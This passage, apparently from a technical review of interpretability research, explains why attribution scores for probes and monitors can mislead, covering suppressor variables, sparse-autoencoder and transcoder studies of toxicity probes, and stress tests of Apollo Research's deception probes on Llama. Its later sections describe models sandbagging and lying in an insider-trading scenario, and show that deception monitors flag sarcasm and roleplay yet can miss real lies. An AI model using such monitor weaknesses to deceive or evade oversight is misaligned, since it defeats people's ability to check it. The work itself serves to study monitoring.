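Both maps are correct, but the engineer should use the filter and the surgeon should use the pattern. If the engineer removed channel 2 because its entry in the pattern is zero, only s + d would remain, and half its variance is noise. A surgeon using the filter would look at tissue that has nothing to do with the function.

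Even a pattern doesn't fully answer the surgeon's question. The researchers acknowledge that it also highlights channels related to other brain processes if those processes are correlated with the one under study. A region might carry a copy of a signal that another region produces and uses. Learning whether a function depends on a region requires seeing what happens when that region stops working.

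A linear probe's weight vector is a filter in the same sense. Multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations gives a pattern, which shows which coordinates vary with the probe's score. This is useful for studying how the lower layers represent a concept. But the pattern depends only on the weight vector and the statistics of the activations, so, like the filter, it gives no information about what the upper layers do.

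The distinction may also help explain why the best direction for detecting a property can differ from the best one for steering with it. When two classes have the same covariance, the pattern of the best linear classifier is proportional to the difference between the class averages. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes experiment, a direction of this kind steered replies better than the attention probe's direction.

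### Attribution methods score suppressors too

Most modern attribution methods have the same problem. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out the scores that common methods give in a two-channel problem of this kind. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, the usual versions of SHAP (software that estimates Shapley values) and several other methods gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

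To see how this happens in the first example, suppose that in one recording s = 1 and d = 3, so the channels read 4 and 3 and the decoder outputs 1.

| Method | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder weight | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value, replacing a missing channel with its average | 4 | −3 |
| Shapley value, guessing a missing channel from the other | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows each weight times the channel's distance from its average of 0. Integrated gradients give the same numbers if the baseline is the average. Channel 2 has a score of −3, three times the size of the output, although it contains no signal.

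The third row accounts for the correlation between the channels, and channel 2 still gets a score. If s and d are Gaussian and we know only that channel 1 reads 4, our best guess for s is 2, because signal and disturbance are equally likely to explain the reading. Learning that channel 2 reads 3 then lowers the guess to 1, a change of −1. If we learn channel 2's reading first, our guess for s stays at 0. Channel 2's score is the average of these two changes, −1 and 0, which is −0.5.

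Martin and Haufe (2026) give a medical example of the same effect in *cc-Shapley*. Eating a high-carbohydrate breakfast before a blood test for diabetes raises a patient's blood glucose. The Shapley values then show the breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is reasonable for prediction, since the meal offers another explanation for a high reading, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that such a breakfast protects against diabetes.

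In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters with more channels. They generated 64-pixel images in which they knew which pixels were related to the class, and trained linear classifiers that became nearly perfect when the signal was strong. They then tested whether attribution scores separated the related pixels from the rest. Pattern-based methods came close to a perfect AUROC, while LIME and two methods that shuffle one pixel's values at a time leveled off at around 0.6. A few methods scored a corner containing only the disturbance higher than a corner containing only the signal.

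Islam and Surdeanu removed the marked words to see whether the classifier got worse. That kind of test can't catch this error, because removing channel 2 does make the decoder worse, so a method that gives channel 2 a high score passes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about such "faithfulness" tests in general and gives an example that would matter to an auditor. If a hiring model has a large weight on an applicant's sex, the model may be discriminating, or it may be subtracting the influence of sex from some other measurement, and the auditor can't tell which from the weight.

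### Whether the attribution is wrong

The nonzero score for channel 2 is still true of the decoder, because the decoder's output depends on that channel. If channel 1 stays at 4 and channel 2 drops from 3 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 2. A score of zero would fail to describe this dependence.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues take a similar position in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). They compare the two kinds of Shapley value in the table and argue that the right choice depends on the application. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the kind that treats features separately (the table's second row). A rejected applicant would want to know which changes lower the predicted risk, because the bank's decision depends on the model.

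They then simulated a search for genes that affect the response to a drug, with 40 real causes among 1,000 genes. The kind of importance score that accounts for correlations found more of the real causes, because it spreads credit over correlated features, including some that the model doesn't use. In a separate example, it gave body mass index part of the credit for a mortality prediction, even though body mass index wasn't an input to the model.

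Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model can help with debugging, but they object that correlated features can't really change independently. In the brain example, a stronger heartbeat raises both channels by the same amount and doesn't change the output. To get the reading (4, 2) in the reply above, someone has to edit one channel by hand. Haufe and colleagues (2026) go further and question whether it makes sense to say that a model "uses" a feature when the model's output is statistically independent of that feature.

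The two sides mostly disagree about which change to imagine. The output changes if channel 2 alone changes, but not if the heartbeat does. An attribution is useful when its readers know which of these changes it describes, and the word "important" doesn't specify which.

The choice also matters for monitors. Suppose a toxicity probe reads two coordinates of an activation. The first rises with both abuse and informal language, and the second rises only with informal language. The probe learns the weights (1, −1). If the word "dude" raises both coordinates by 1, deleting it doesn't change the probe's score, so a tool that highlights important words would not highlight it. But a tool that scores coordinates would show that informality strongly lowered the score. A reviewer could easily conclude that the base model treats informal messages as safer, when the probe is only subtracting the effect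 of informal language on the first coordinate.

Attribution scores can't show whether a model uses a feature as a clue to the answer or only to remove unwanted variation. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses an image classifier that uses a watermark only to remove unwanted variation. The watermark can get a high score, just as it would in *shortcut learning*, where a model relies on an incidental clue that happens to accompany the right answer in training. Telling the two apart requires knowing how the data arose.

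*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) tries to build that knowledge into a method, PatternLocal, which extends patterns to nonlinear classifiers. It fits a simple linear model to the classifier around one input, then uses nearby training examples to turn the model's weights into a pattern. On synthetic images, PatternLocal clearly beat other attribution methods on the harder tasks. On one task, with shapes that moved around in correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better, although they ignore the classifier. The method also needs representative training data in which the same position means roughly the same thing across examples. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen warn that this may not hold for user-generated content, which is what most monitors read.

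Martin and Haufe object that scoring features one at a time, as patterns do, misses combinations. For example, if the answer depends on whether two features have the same sign, neither feature alone predicts it. Their alternative accounts for combinations, but it uses hypothetical interventions on the other features instead of their observed values, and it gives the breakfast a score of zero. Computing this score requires knowing which features cause which, which is easy for the blood test, but nobody knows this for the thousands of coordinates in a language model's activations.

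### Sparse autoencoder features

Language models are much easier to experiment on than brains because researchers can change almost any activation and see what the model does. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used such changes to test attributions for a sentiment probe. The base model was GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

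Their probe doesn't read the raw activations. A single coordinate of an activation tends to respond to many unrelated things, partly because a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns an activation z into a much longer list of numbers a₁, a₂, …, most of which are zero for any given text. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

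z ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

The training rewards accurate rebuilding with few nonzero numbers. Each position i in the list is a *feature*, with its own direction dᵢ, and aᵢ measures how active the feature is. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable idea, such as praise or a particular language. To label a feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most. Xie and Al-Moubayed point out that these texts show when a feature is active but not how it affects the model.

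They used an existing autoencoder with 32,768 features, which takes GPT-2's activations after the eighth of the model's 12 layers. For each of thousands of one-sentence movie reviews, they recorded the features at the last token and trained two probes to predict whether the review was positive. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used only 116 features, chosen because they were active reasonably often and had a nonzero weight in the linear probe. The linear probe was right about 76% of the time and the neural network about 74%. A classifier that used only a list of sentiment words was right 63% of the time, so the linear probe had learned more than obvious vocabulary.

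### From the probe's scores to the model's behavior

Xie and Al-Moubayed scored the features with three methods that explain the probe's output: SHAP, integrated gradients and a cruder one that multiplies the gradient by a feature's distance from its average. They averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews that they hadn't used for training.

Then they intervened on GPT-2. They ran a review through the lower layers, encoded the activation as features, increased one feature at the last token, decoded the edited features, and ran the upper layers on the result. They measured how strongly the model favored "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared this with a run in which they encoded and decoded the activation without editing it, because the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly and this alone changes the output a little.

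The attributions therefore explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. This deliberate mismatch makes the experiment a direct test of second-order explanations. If explaining the probe also explained GPT-2, the features with high scores should be the ones that change GPT-2's output.

The researchers distinguished two ways a score could be right. It is right about *importance* if features with large scores have large effects, and right about *direction* if features with positive scores push the model toward "wonderful" and those with negative scores push it toward "awful". They measured both with rank correlations over the 116 features, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

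| Probe | Score given to each feature | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times distance | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural network | Size of the weights | −0.011 | – |

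(An asterisk marks results that remained significant after a correction for running many tests. The size of the weights has no sign, so it can't predict a direction.)

For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42, 0.62 and 0.80. Their correlations with the effects on GPT-2 were much lower, at most 0.28 for importance and slightly below zero for direction. The linear probe's plain weight was the best guide to direction but did poorly on importance. A developer would need one score to learn which features matter and another to learn the direction of their effects, and neither score would be very good.

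Even these results are somewhat fragile. The researchers count four significant results out of eight for the linear probe, but three of those are the same number because the three attribution methods are algebraically identical for such a probe. When they repeated the experiment with ten random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 tests was significant after the correction. Sets of 20 are small, so this doesn't rule out a modest relation.

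The failure on direction may also say less about Shapley values than it appears to. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is

Φⱼ = wⱼ · (average of feature j over the 2,000 reviews − its average over 100 training reviews)

Both groups of reviews are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference in brackets is mostly sampling noise and its sign is nearly random. Multiplying the weight by a random sign would destroy the weight's information about direction, which fits the drop from 0.410 to −0.054. The same noise may also explain some of the agreement between methods on the neural network, because all three multiply by a feature's distance from the same baseline.

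Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested scores for individual reviews, which avoid this averaging. For each of 100 reviews, they set one feature at a time to zero and compared the effects with that review's SHAP scores. The individual scores initially predicted importance much better than the averaged ones, with a correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe, but this comparison favored them because they reflect which features are active. Many features were inactive in a given review, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

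Among active features only, the individual scores no longer predicted importance better than the averaged scores, and for the neural network they did worse. They still predicted direction better, but their correlations with the actual effects were just 0.14 and 0.09. So removing the noisy average helps, but the link between the probe's explanation and the model's behavior remains weak.

### Adding and deleting a sentiment word

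A weak correlation could mean that the attributions are poor guides to GPT-2, or that the experiment is too noisy to detect good ones. To help distinguish these possibilities, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences that differed in a known way. In some pairs, they added a short clause with a sentiment word, such as "it was wonderful", to a neutral sentence. In others, they deleted the only sentiment word from a review.

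The first check was whether GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction. It did in 70% of the insertions and 77% of the deletions, where guessing would give 50%. The measurement therefore picks up changes in sentiment, but it often gets their direction wrong, even when the change is obvious.

Next they tested whether the attributions could pick out the features whose activity had changed. For insertions, SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.792, well above chance, and the probe's weights reached 0.610. For deletions, SHAP reached only 0.520, close to chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, so none stands out. Position may also matter, because an added clause comes at the end of the sentence, next to the token where the probe is applied, while a deleted word could have been anywhere.

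The study's most encouraging number, 0.792, mostly concerns the lower layers. A feature counts as correct if the edit changed its activity, whether or not GPT-2's output depends on that feature. When the researchers compared the scores with each feature's measured contribution to the output, the correlation was 0.54 for insertions and 0.25 for deletions. An attribution can thus detect fairly well that something was added to a text. A reviewer should be more careful with low scores, since they don't show that a missing word made no difference.

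### What agreement between methods is worth

The exact numbers may not generalize, because GPT-2 Small is tiny and old by the standards of 2026 and the study covers one autoencoder, one layer and one task. GPT-2 was also continuing a movie review rather than judging its sentiment, and "wonderful" and "awful" may both have been unlikely next words. A feature could strongly affect how the model continues the review without affecting the margin between those two words. Attributions might match effects more closely in a larger model that has to state its judgment.

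The point about agreement depends less on these details. For the linear probe, the three attribution methods agreed perfectly but failed to predict the direction of the effects on GPT-2. None of them runs GPT-2's last four layers, so their agreement can't be evidence of what those layers do.

When different explainers agree, a developer can be more confident that the scores describe the probe and aren't a quirk of one method, but the agreement isn't evidence about the base model.

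## A toxicity probe and the word the model writes next

The sentiment experiment explained only the probe's score, but Palit and colleagues also explained the model's output. On the same prompts, they traced a probe's score and the model's next token back through the model, then removed parts of each explanation to see whether the score or the token changed. Their toxicity experiment is a real version of the invented two-coordinate example, with hundreds of internal features instead of three phrases.

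They used two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. To follow what they did, we need to understand two tools that other researchers built to explain how a model chooses a token.

### Transcoders

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads and a small neural network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position separately. MLPs are hard to trace through because their outputs depend nonlinearly on their inputs, and because their units mix unrelated concepts, as the coordinates of an activation do.

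A *transcoder* is a more readable substitute for an MLP. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace how features in one layer activate features in another. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output instead of rebuilding x:

MLP(x) ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training again keeps most features inactive. The predicted output is a sum, so each feature's contribution is easy to calculate.

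Palit and colleagues used *cross-layer transcoders*, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing* that this removes a lot of duplication. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1.

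Swapping every MLP for transcoder features gives a *replacement model*, a rough copy of the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, after the researchers had filtered out easy ones. To study a particular prompt, they add each transcoder's error back in as a constant and freeze the attention patterns (which positions each head takes information from) at their values in the original model. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though possibly by different steps.

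### Tracing a token back to the prompt

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of the corrected copy's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the transcoder errors and one or more targets. Each edge has a weight:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The first factor is the activity of the source node s, and the second, w, is how much one unit of that activity adds to the input of node t. A feature with an activity of 2 and a w of 0.5 contributes 1. With attention frozen and the MLPs replaced, the contributions to a node add up exactly to its input.

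Software builds the graph backwards from a target, normally the *logit* of a likely next token (the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities). It computes every edge into the target, then every edge into the features those edges came from, and so on back to the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales those entering each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.2. Summing over paths of every length gives the influence of each node on each other node:

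B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A is now the matrix of rescaled edges. Palit and colleagues kept the features that together account for 80% of the influence on the target.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library that Palit and colleagues used, and gives a simple example. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2-2B gives "Austin" a probability of 44%. The graph contains features for Texas between the Dallas token and the answer. To test whether these features affect the answer, the researchers pushed them strongly negative and turned on features for California. "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%, and "Austin" dropped to 9%.

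Both the graph and the intervention are necessary. The graph suggested a mechanism, but it describes the corrected copy, so only the intervention could test that mechanism in the original model.

### Changing the target to a probe's score

Palit and colleagues' method, *concept-targeted attribution*, replaces the last node of the graph, a token's logit, with a probe's raw score, w·h, at one layer. The rest of the procedure stays the same. The probe's graph has to end at the layer the probe reads, while the token's graph can include features from any layer.

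For each probe, the researchers collected 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples and saved the activation at the last token. The probe's direction is the difference between the two class averages:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

rescaled to a length of 1. They chose the layer where the average score of positive examples rose most steeply, on the grounds that a later layer might only be carrying information that an earlier one had produced. For toxicity in Gemma, this was layer 22 of 26.

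The paper reports 90% accuracy for the toxicity probe, but the researchers measured this with a different direction from w, the one the graphs explain. They got it by correcting w for the covariance of the activations. In the terms used for brain decoders, the corrected direction is a filter and w is a pattern. A deployed monitor would probably use the filter because it is more accurate, and the filter's graph could contain other features, including suppressors.

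### Removing the features of one graph

For each prompt, the researchers built both graphs and sorted the features into three sets: those only in the probe's graph, those only in the token's graph, and those in both. They removed one set at a time and recorded the probe's score and whether the model's most likely next token had changed. They did this for 50 prompts per probe.

| Model and probe | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
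|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0%) | −0.48 (100%) | 0.45 (25%) |
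| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0%) | 0.57 (100%) | −0.33 (58%) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

(Each cell gives the average probe score after the removal, with the share of prompts whose most likely next token changed in brackets.)

In Gemma, removing about 190 probe-only features cut the toxicity probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token on any prompt. Removing about 347 token-only features changed the next token on every prompt but barely changed the score.

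Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. If one patient's brain injury impairs ability A but not B, and another's impairs B but not A, the two abilities probably depend on at least partly different tissue.

Truthfulness fits the pattern less well. In Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 12 points and changed the next token on 25% of prompts. Removing the shared features nearly eliminated the score and changed the next token on 67%. Palit and colleagues conclude that checking facts partly relies on the same machinery as producing text.

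In Llama, the truthfulness probe read layer 1, where its accuracy was 55.2%, barely better than guessing. Only about 11 features were unique to its graph, and removing them changed the score by 0.001. Removing the token-only features changed it twenty times as much, by 0.020, which is the reverse of what a dissociation would produce. The paper counts the 100% change in tokens as a clean result, even though this probe had almost no signal to begin with.

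The other rows are odd too. Gemma's reasoning probe gave every test prompt a negative score, so removing features moved the score up toward zero. The researchers say the sentiment score in Llama also rose toward zero, but it went from −0.47 to 2.40, ending about five times as far from zero. Removing features clearly changes the probe's score, but the change doesn't always mean that a concept was lost.

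### Whether knowing and saying are separate

The paper concludes that "knowing and saying" depend on distinct circuits that interventions can separate, but the experiment supports a weaker claim. Jin and Harrasse (2026) repeat the paper's conclusion in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, a talk about this and related work (Jin is one of the paper's authors). If the conclusion were right, explaining a monitor's toxicity flag would reveal almost nothing about the model's next word.

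Part of the separation comes from how the researchers chose the features. A feature is in the probe-only set because its estimated influence on the next token was too small to survive pruning. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, removing these features should rarely change the token. Likewise, removing token-only features should rarely change the probe's score. In contrast, nobody selects brain injuries for having no predicted effect on the second ability.

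The selection isn't perfect, since the pruned features could together still have up to 20% of the influence. They can matter, because 25% of tokens changed for truthfulness. But even if two graphs were almost identical, their leftover features would tend to dissociate.

Also, some token-only features are in layers above the probe, so removing them can't change its score, whatever they represent. In Llama, the token's graph had about 371 features when the probe read layer 1 and about 372 when it read layer 14, so the graph evidently doesn't stop at the probe's layer.

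The size of the drop in the probe's score is more informative than the zeros. Removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score by 61 points, so a large part of the score comes from features with little influence on the next token.

But removing the shared features, of which there were fewer (about 166), lowered the score by 66 points and changed the next token on 38% of prompts. In Gemma, the shared features mattered more to the score than the probe-only features for toxicity, reasoning and truthfulness. The exception was sentiment, where removing the shared features lowered the score by 28 points and removing the probe-only features lowered it by 40. The shared features made up between 46% and 60% of the probes' graphs. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the features behind the probe's score and those behind generation are "largely non-overlapping".

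A control with random features would help to interpret the changes in tokens, because removing any 347 active features may disrupt a small model enough to change its next token. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces circuits in the Qwen-3 models, compares the effect of a circuit's features with that of arbitrary features from the same layers. Palit and colleagues report no such ablation. They use random features only to compare how often features appear in the graphs. Gemma also has 1.8 to 4.2 times as many token-only features as probe-only features, so some of the contrast between 100% and 0% could come from removing more of the model.

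Interventions of this kind also tend to confirm part of what the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next node is "nearly forced to be confirmed", because the graph and the intervention use the same sums. Effects that pass through several features provide the real test. Across 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature. That's fairly good for a whole graph, but sorting individual features into sets could still produce mistakes.

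Palit and colleagues also measured the output less finely than the probe's score, recording only whether the token changed. If the model's probability for "removed" fell from 90% to 50%, and no other word overtook it, the experiment would record no change. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change a prediction, even when the feature plays the role they expect, and that they often have to push features to negative values. Comparing token probabilities before and after each removal would be more sensitive, and Palit and colleagues could do this with the same runs.

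A single next token is also a small sample of behavior. The experiments used sentences like those in the probes' training data, such as rude comments and movie reviews, so the next token mostly continues the text. Toxicity may have little effect on that token and still affect whether the model later refuses a request, softens its tone or warns the user. To test this, the researchers would have to let the model write a full reply or ask it to judge the text. They could also remove the probe's whole direction from the activations, including the part that comes from the shared features.

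The experiment gives good evidence that a large part of a toxicity score can disappear without changing the most likely next word, so an explanation of the score doesn't necessarily explain the word. It doesn't show that the model recognizes toxicity in one place and writes from another. In their slides, Jin and Harrasse warn "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real" and add that researchers don't yet know whether a circuit they find is the mechanism or just one of several.

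### What the probes respond to

The graphs are better supported as explanations of the probes. For each property, Palit and colleagues took 100 prompts and listed the most active features in each probe's graph. They then fitted a linear model that predicted the probe's score from which features were present.

This worked well for toxicity. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86. Most of the predictive power came from two features in the first layer. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other to expletives and slurs. Each was active in roughly half the prompts and, when active, shifted the predicted score by more than 17 points.

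The training data explains why. The toxicity examples came from ParaDetox, a collection of rude sentences paired with polite rewrites. The researchers chose it because both sentences in a pair have the same topic. They argue that the probe can't rely on topical keywords and must isolate "the latent intent to harm". But the paired sentences still differ mainly in their rude wording, which a probe can learn to detect.

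We can see this from the way the probe is built. If an activation is roughly a sum of feature contributions, then the difference between the class averages is

w ≈ Σᵢ (average of fᵢ on toxic text − average of fᵢ on polite text) · dᵢ

A feature that is equally active on both kinds of text cancels out. A feature for expletives doesn't, so its direction becomes part of the probe. (The sum leaves out whatever the attention heads contribute, but the same reasoning applies to that.)

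The slur features thus tell us about the training data, because w records how the two classes of text differ. They also tell us about Gemma's lower layers, which turn slurs into a signal along w; removing the relevant features from the model did lower the score. A developer could reasonably predict that this probe will respond to a slur quoted in a moderation report and may miss a politely worded threat, and could check both predictions with a few test sentences.

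The truthfulness probe's data combined statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and a set of counterfactuals. One of the probe's most informative features responds to the names of cities and countries. The researchers call it a falsehood detector and suggest that it picks up mismatches such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". But the correct version also contains a city and a country. A feature that only detects place names would show which part of the dataset a statement came from, but couldn't distinguish true from false within that part.

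The reasoning probe showed a similar pattern. Its positive examples were questions that require combining several facts, and its negative examples were simple trivia questions. One feature, which responds to two-way comparisons such as "formal or casual", appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none for the trivia questions. The probe may be partly detecting a phrasing common in the reasoning questions.

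For sentiment, the feature with the largest weight in the linear model was present in 87 of 100 prompts. It was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it can't help the probe much in distinguishing them. The researchers conclude that it detects the style of a film review. Together, the features explained at most 23% of the variance in the sentiment score at any layer, and 8% at the layer the probe read. Palit and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends on negation, metaphor and the like, which a list of features doesn't capture.

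The film-review feature is also the expletive feature from the toxicity graphs, with the same layer and number. It may respond to strong evaluative language in general, or one of the labels may be wrong. Labeling features from the texts that activate them is error-prone even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They discovered the error only because they could test every two-digit addition, and nobody can test a slur feature on every possible sentence.

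Palit and colleagues also predicted the accuracy of Gemma's probes at different layers from the shape of their graphs, using 35 measurements such as how concentrated the influence is in a few nodes. The predicted and actual accuracies had a rank correlation of 0.91. However, from the middle of the model on, graphs at neighboring layers share about 90% of their features, so the test layers often had near-copies in the training set. In Llama, the correlation within each concept was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.

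The role of the first layer needs more checking. Cross-layer transcoders can make a computation look shallower than it is, because a feature at layer 0 can write directly to layer 20. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same output, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. A longer post with the same title gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where ordinary and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behavior.

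For the toxicity probe, the middle layers may perform computations that the graph attributes to the first layers, such as distinguishing a quoted slur from one aimed at the reader. Building the same graphs with ordinary transcoders, which already exist for both models, would be a good way to check this.

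## Deception probes that fire on honest falsehoods

Toxicity is mostly a property of the text, so a reviewer can check a toxicity flag by reading the flagged words. Whether a statement is deceptive also depends on what the speaker believes and intends. A deception probe's flag therefore seems to describe the model itself, and readers can easily mistake an explanation of the flag for evidence of the model's motives.

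### Two probes for Llama

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a widely used set of deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They used two training sets, and their main probes are logistic regressions, a kind of linear probe.

One set, Instructed-Pairs, presents each of its true statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The probe learns to tell the two versions apart. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement. An unfinished sentence such as "The largest country in the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can't rely on falsehood in the text. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, left out the same tokens so that their probes would mainly capture the model's intent to be dishonest. But the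 two versions differ only in the instruction, so a probe that detected nothing except an instruction to play a dishonest character would tell them apart perfectly.

In the other set, Roleplaying, Llama plays characters with a reason to lie. In one scenario, an athlete with a swollen ankle wants to play in front of scouts and tells the coach that the ankle is fine.

The probe scores a reply by averaging its scores for every token. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Instructed-Pairs probe at layer 22 and matched the original results. On Roleplaying, it had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the lies with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary instruction-following conversations.

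The Apollo team also wanted the probes to work in more realistic settings. In one, Llama acts as a stock trader that has used inside information and must report to its manager. In another, Llama *sandbags*, meaning it deliberately does badly on some tasks. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) lists 473 examples of the trading report and 1,000 of sandbagging. According to Bajwa and Poesio, logistic regression was the best of several probe types at distinguishing deceptive replies from conversations unrelated to deception.

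Ordinary conversations rarely mention lying, so a probe could tell them from deceptive replies by detecting that topic. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probes may respond to topics related to deception rather than deception itself.

### Sarcasm, games and actors

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Position*, which argues that research on humanlike failures of AI systems needs stronger evidence. They wrote prompts that lead Llama to say false or deceptive-sounding things without trying to fool anyone, then ran both probes on the replies, so every flag was a false alarm.

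| Test | What Llama says | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is completely unknown, "yeah right" | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Recital | A student's excuse, spoken by an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 96% (Roleplaying probe), 4% (Instructed-Pairs probe) |
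| Visiting alien | Facts about Earth from a newcomer | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | The athlete's lie in other words | Below 36% |
| Translation | A false claim of sickness, put into Spanish | Below 36% |

(A set of counterfactual prompts also gave 87–100%. Where the table gives one range, it covers both probes.)

The researchers conclude that these probes don't detect a high-level intent to deceive. They suggest that the probes respond to a roleplaying frame, to incorrect information or to text merely related to deception.

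The Instructed-Pairs probe flagged almost none of the peasant's replies but at least 87% of the replies in the "wrong answers only" game. Incorrect information alone can't explain this difference. The game calls for false statements, much as the training instruction calls for dishonest ones, whereas the peasant prompt calls for sincere but outdated beliefs. So this probe may mostly detect that someone has asked Llama to say something false. The Roleplaying probe, which was trained on characters in scenes, did flag the peasant.

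The low rates are less reassuring than they look. The example reply that Gupta and colleagues print for the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so it isn't false. The sample paraphrase and translation surround the lie with harmless sentences about the task, such as "Here's a paraphrased version of the response". The score is an average over the whole reply, so these sentences could lower it even if the lie itself scores high. Scoring only the tokens of the paraphrased lie would show whether the probe gives the lie a low score when the task is harmless.

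The Instructed-Pairs probe was trained only on unfinished statements, but Gupta and colleagues' stress tests applied it to entire replies, including the endings that make a statement false. Some false alarms may therefore come from kinds of token positions that were absent from its training data. Still, Casademunt and colleagues also scored every token of the reply when they reproduced the probe's good result on Roleplaying, so the same mismatch exists in its normal use.

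Gupta and colleagues say that their results for these two probes may not carry over to other kinds of probe, training data or models. Results elsewhere are mixed. When Casademunt and colleagues used the Instructed-Pairs recipe on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, their best configuration had an AUROC of only 0.791 on Roleplaying and 0.606 on a set of true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

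Thresholds can also make probes miss lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tested a probe at layer 40 of the same Llama model on a set that included 139 lies. The probe flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, even though its AUROC was 0.936. That AUROC was only slightly above the range for random baselines on this set, which extended to 0.926.

### The same colors for a lie and a line in a play

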